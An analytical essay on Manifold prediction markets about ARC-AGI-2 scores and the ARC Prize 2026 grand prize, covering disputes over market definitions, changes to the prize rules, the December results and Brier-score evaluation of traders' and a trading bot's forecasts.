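Most of the bot's other arguments were also weak. It cited the unclaimed grand prize as evidence that 85% was hard to reach, but the contest's compute limit did not apply to this market. It also cited ARC Prize's view that closing the efficiency gap would take new science, but this market depended only on accuracy, and ARC Prize had called the accuracy gap an engineering problem in the same sentence. The bot's claim that 100 times more compute would bring scores to about 62% had already proved wrong.

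Its argument that the last few tasks would be the hardest held up better. Scores on the verified leaderboard rose 30 points between December and February, but the next eight points, up to GPT-5.6's 92.5%, took until July.

| Stage of the market | Price of YES | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| After the bot's correction | 57% | 37 |
| Before the definition of 24 February | 20% | 49 |
| After the definition, in early March or later | 32% | 58 |
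| By 24 March | 18% | 63 |

An archived copy on Manifold shows that the steepest fall, from 57% to 20%, came before the creator had defined anything. Traders did not explain it. They may have decided that a further gain of seven tasks in five or six weeks was unlikely, or one or two of them may have sold heavily, since total trading volume was only about Ṁ3,000.

The case for YES then got stronger. One trader sold Ṁ180 of NO shares, expecting GPT-5.3 to come out that week and score above 90%. Another linked to the launch post of Confluence Labs, whose scaffold uses language models to write programs that solve the puzzles. The company had published its code so that others could reproduce its 97.9% score. The trader noted that this score was on the public set and that a formal run on hidden puzzles was still to come.

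On 24 February, snigus defined "model" as a single integrated model, possibly with one general-purpose scaffold, such as a Claude Opus model working from one prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The trader eapache suspected that the aim was to disqualify Confluence Labs and found the definition "slightly incoherent". Confluence also used a single model, Gemini, and Claude Code frequently starts several helper agents in parallel, much as Confluence's scripts did. eapache argued that if the market allowed only one prompt and one response, it would rule out nearly every modern entry on the leaderboard.

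In reply, snigus said that Confluence had clearly built its scaffold for ARC-AGI, while Claude Code was a general tool, but added that they might be mistaken about this.

Manifold's automatic summary made the rule more confusing by adding that a model had to reach the score "without agents". That would exclude Claude Code, which the same summary gave as an acceptable example. The extra condition probably came from a misreading of the label "snigus, not agents", which snigus had put on the comment to show that a human was writing.

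The creator's distinction was workable, and the foundation later used a similar one for ARC-AGI-3, its 2026 benchmark of interactive games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects scaffolds made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports evidence that a purpose-built scaffold can inflate a score. With a hand-made scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

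But eapache was right that the boundary is blurry. ARC Prize expected companies to build general versions of these refinement methods into their own systems, so a technique that counted as a scaffold in February could become part of a "single integrated model" a few months later. The objection about the leaderboard was overstated, though, because Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro had set their verified scores without an outside scaffold.

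A trader called SimonSteshin complained that the creator had changed the question after people had bet on it, and sold Ṁ11 of YES shares. snigus replied that their interpretation was reasonable but conceded that it might not be the only reasonable one. They said they had no stake in the market and that traders could have asked for clarification earlier. They also felt "a bit bad about it" and offered to make up the difference if SimonSteshin sold at a loss.

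SimonSteshin had a fair point, because the title did not rule out a scaffold around an AI model. But the choice of test set affected the outcome at least as much as the definition did. The results above 90% all came from purpose-built scaffolds tested on the public set. If the market had required a verified score, Confluence's 97.9% would not have counted under either definition until the foundation had tested the system itself. The creator of a later Manifold market, *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, avoided this problem by accepting only scores from the verified leaderboard.

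In early March a bot, apparently Terminator2 again, bought NO at 29% and estimated the chance of YES at 12%. It welcomed the new definition but claimed that the best single models scored between 30% and 50%, so it had again overlooked Deep Think. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% that month, which left the best verified score at 84.6%, so the market was on course to resolve NO under the creator's definition. By 24 March the probability on Manifold had dropped to 18%.

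## April to December 2026: new prize rules and a winner

The 2026 contest ran from 25 March to 2 November under new rules that no longer required a team to score 85% to win the grand prize. Manifold's market on a grand prize before January 2027 kept criteria based on the old rules, and its price in June was 45%. In December, four teams passed 85%, and the highest scorer won the grand prize.

### The 2026 prize rules

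ARC Prize dropped the 85% condition for the grand prize in a March version of its contest page. It said it would give the prize to the top score because 2026 was the final year for ARC-AGI-2 as a Kaggle contest. The winner would receive $425,000 whatever the score, subject to an interview and conditions on open-sourcing and the type of solution. A separate bonus would go to the first eligible solution to reach 85%.

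By June, ARC Prize had changed the rules on its page again. The grand prize was now $275,000 for the best write-up of a solution. Judges would rate each write-up from 0 to 5 on six equally weighted criteria, and the rules set no minimum score on the puzzles.

| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Grand prize goes to | Top score on the private set | Best-rated solution write-up |
| Grand prize amount | $425,000 (as first prize) | $275,000 |
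| First prize for score | The grand prize itself | $75,000 |
| Bonus for reaching 85% | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Total, including lower places | $700,000 | $700,000 |

The June page described the winner as the "highest scoring Solution Writeup", which could be misread as the highest score on the puzzles. Under both versions, an unclaimed bonus would also carry over to 2027, which seems to conflict with 2026 being the final year.

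Under either version, ARC Prize planned to pay a grand prize in 2026 even if nobody scored near 85%. Anyone betting on the prize had to decide whether that payment would count.

### How the market's criteria fitted the new rules

The January 2027 Manifold market had the same clauses as its predecessor for January 2026. Under its opening sentence, the market would resolve YES if the foundation announced and awarded "any portion of the $1 million Grand Prize" before the deadline. A "primary rule" required a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or an official successor. If the test or threshold changed, payment of the ARC Grand Prize, or a "public, binding commitment" to pay it, would count under a rule-change clause.

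While the prize required 85%, these clauses could hardly disagree. Under the 2026 rules they could.

| Event | Opening sentence | Primary rule | Rule-change clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize pays the grand prize to a team at 60% | YES | NO | YES |
| ARC Prize pays the grand prize to a team above 85% | YES | YES | YES |
| ARC Prize promises the prize but has no winner yet | NO | NO | YES, if the promise is binding |

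The table leaves out the "$1 million" figure because ARC Prize offered no grand prize of that size in 2025 or 2026. The phrase "any portion" suggests that the amount was not supposed to matter. On a strict reading, arguably nothing the foundation did would satisfy the opening sentence, which would make the bet pointless.

With a winner at 60%, holders of YES shares could argue that removing a threshold counts as altering it. They could add that ARC Prize had published a new test, ARC-AGI-3, in March, and that this alone triggered the clause. Holders of NO shares could reply that 85% was still the contest's stated objective and the condition for the bonus, and that a "primary" rule should take precedence. The YES reading fits the wording better, because a clause for changed rules would have little purpose if the old threshold still applied. But the market's creator could have defended either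 decision.

The June rules also allowed the write-up prize and the top score to go to different teams. For example, one team could have won the bonus with 86% while another won the grand prize with 60%. The submission that reached 85% would then not have been the one that won the grand prize.

A winner above 85% would satisfy all three clauses, whether ARC Prize paid for the score or the write-up.

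The promise alone is a weaker case for YES, although a literal reading of the rule-change clause might have settled the market in March, before any team had entered. The March promise was conditional, and in its contest overview ARC Prize kept sole discretion over the prizes, including the right to issue fewer of them. ARC Prize had also publicly offered a grand prize in earlier contests, so if a general offer to some future winner counted, there would have been very little to bet on. "Commitment" makes more sense as a promise to pay a particular winner, such as one named in December but not due to be paid until January.

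### The price in June and the case for 12%

In February 2025, before ARC-AGI-2 came out, the market was at 45%. According to an early copy on Manifold, its description then listed 85% as the contest's goal and had no clause for rule changes. The market was at 55% by 16 December 2025, 46% by 7 February 2026 and 45% again by 17 June, with 83 traders.

Between the last two prices, the best verified score passed 85% and ARC Prize separated the grand prize from that mark. Both changes should have made YES more likely, but the price fell by a point. Only eight more people had traded, so many of the earlier traders may never have read the new rules.

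Traders may also have known the rules but doubted that the creator would accept a low-scoring winner. Suppose a trader was sure that ARC Prize would pay the grand prize to somebody and gave a 12% chance that the winner would score at least 85%. If *q* is the chance that the creator would accept a lower score, the total chance of YES is 0.12 + 0.88*q*, which is 45% when *q* is 0.375. A trader could therefore think a winning score of at least 85% very unlikely and still accept a price of 45%, provided that they gave the rule-change clause a reasonable chance.

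The 12% is a trading bot's estimate for the whole market. With eight months left, the bot argued on Manifold that the best contest score was 24%, 61 points below the threshold, and that even models without the contest's limits reached only about 77%. ARC-AGI-1 had gone unbeaten for years, and ARC-AGI-2 was designed to be harder. The bot also thought the announcement of ARC-AGI-3 showed that the foundation expected nobody to win the older prize.

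The bot offered to buy Ṁ45 of NO at 40%. At that price a NO share costs Ṁ0.60, so the order would buy 75 shares. By the bot's estimate, it would make Ṁ21 on average, and it would lose the full Ṁ45 if the answer was YES.

Two of the bot's premises were wrong when it made the bet. Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% in February, well above the 77% that the bot gave as the best result. ARC Prize had also concluded from the end of the ARC-AGI-2 contest that it should award the grand prize in 2026, the opposite of what the bot concluded.

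The 24% figure was correct, but it was a poor guide to what teams could achieve by November. The bot treated the 61-point gap as too large to close in eight months because progress on ARC-AGI-1 had been slow, but entrants closed it on ARC-AGI-2 in one contest.

### The results of 4 December

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% on the private set. NVARC had won the previous year with 24.03%. Chen's score equals 109.5 of the 120 tasks, 7.5 more than the 85% mark requires. A system whose true level was 85% would rarely score that high by luck.

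Tufa Labs came second, and two more teams passed 85%. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source and can run offline. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's system works.

The offline rule excludes direct use of commercial models, though Chen could still have used them to prepare the entry. The program could include other people's code and methods only if their licences allowed public sharing.

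A larger computing budget was probably not the main reason for the rise either. In July 2026, ARC Prize still described contest entries as limited to $50 of compute, as in 2025, although that description may have been left over from the earlier contest.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a less successful entry that uses no neural network. AlexNot writes candidate programs for each puzzle and repeatedly changes them, favouring short programs that reproduce the demonstration grids. On its own, it solved 13.33% of the public set, using 30 seconds of CPU time per task.

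AlexNot could attempt all 240 contest tasks in under five minutes, which left nearly the whole time allowance for a second solver. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC's 2025 system and reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, about four points above NVARC's live score the year before. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

Neither result has a date, so they cannot show when during the year scores rose sharply. They suggest that modest additions to the 2025 methods were not enough to match the top four teams, which scored more than twice as high as either entry. Those teams probably had either much stronger models or a different way of using them. Because four teams scored that high in the same contest, the explanation is unlikely to be a technique that only Chen knew.

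The number of teams also grew, from 1,455 in the single competition of 2025 to 8,466 across the two Kaggle competitions of 2026, on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The 2026 teams submitted 98,208 entries. More entrants mean more chances of an unusually good solution, which forecasters who looked only at the previous winner's score could not have taken into account.

### What the 85% score unlocked

EconoTimes reported that Chen had won the first ARC-AGI grand prize but did not say whether the prize was for the score or the write-up. Faisal wrote that a score of 85% unlocks the grand prize. That was the rule in 2025, when ARC Prize also used the word "unlocked", but it contradicts the June 2026 rules.

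The reported payments fit the June rules better. By Faisal's account, the four teams above 85% shared a bonus of $150,000, the amount on the June page, and Chen received roughly $450,000 in total. If the teams split the bonus equally, the sum works out as follows:

- first prize for the score: $75,000
- a quarter of the bonus: $37,500
- grand prize for the write-up: $275,000
- total: $387,500.

The remaining $62,500 or so could have come from the paper prizes or from Chen's second place on ARC-AGI-3. Without the grand prize, Chen would have needed nearly $340,000 from those sources. Most likely, Chen won the grand prize for the write-up, while the 85% score unlocked only a share of the bonus.

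Some of these details may be wrong. The June page reserved the bonus for the first eligible solution, so if four teams shared it, ARC Prize must have changed that rule or used its discretion. Faisal also says 90 papers were submitted in 2024, but ARC Prize reports 90 for 2025 and 47 for 2024.

The uncertainty about the rules does not affect how the Manifold market should resolve. The winner scored above 85% and received the grand prize before January 2027, so the primary rule and the rule-change clause both lead to YES. Holders of NO shares could point to the missing $1 million, or argue that the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3, which nobody won, had become the real ARC Grand Prize. Both arguments are weak, because the primary rule names ARC-AGI-2 and any portion of the money is enough under the opening sentence.

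The market was still open in the 17 June copy, which predates the results and any dispute about them. The scores below assume that the market resolves YES.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from the outcome. For a forecast *p*, it is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The table includes the scores for a NO resolution to show the risk in each forecast.

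| Forecast | Probability of YES | Brier score if YES | Brier score if NO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, by 16 December 2025 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Market, by 7 February 2026 | 46% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Market, by 17 June 2026 | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Trading bot, spring 2026 | 12% | 0.77 | 0.01 |

With a YES resolution, the June price scored slightly worse than a 50% forecast, and the bot's forecast scored much worse. Traders were closer to the right answer in December 2025 than in June 2026, when they had more evidence.

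A single YES resolution does not show that the 12% forecast was badly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they put at 12% happen about 12% of the time, or roughly one time in eight, and that frequency can only be measured over many events. With 100 unrelated questions at 12%, a calibrated forecaster would expect about 12 to resolve YES, give or take three or so. If 30 did, the forecasts were almost certainly too low.

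Even one outcome is some evidence. A YES was 3.75 times as likely if the true chance was 45% as if it was 12%. Someone who had found the two numbers equally credible should now think there is about a 79% chance that the market's 45% was the right one. The known errors in the bot's argument are better evidence against it than the score, because anyone could have checked them in the spring without knowing who would win.

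Many ARC-AGI-2 markets depended on the same few model releases and contest results, so a forecaster who misjudged one of these could lose on several questions at once. Adding more such markets would therefore help less than adding the same number of independent ones.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed a broader set of forecasts from a 2025 survey by the AI Digest. The 421 respondents predicted the year's best scores on five benchmarks, none of them ARC-AGI.

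| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. This is evidence against a general rule that forecasters underestimate AI benchmark scores, though this group was unusually likely to expect fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their forecasts were also for the best AI systems, which were not subject to the contest's limits on hardware and internet access.

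The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average, 0.26, is close to the Manifold market's 0.30 and to the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get. Three questions are too few to judge calibration.

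The respondents' reasons are more useful for comparison, because the bot made two of the same mistakes when it argued for 12%. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, Epoch AI found that some respondents had stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extrapolating from recent scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, some respondents with lower forecasts started from a record of 55%, although OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%.
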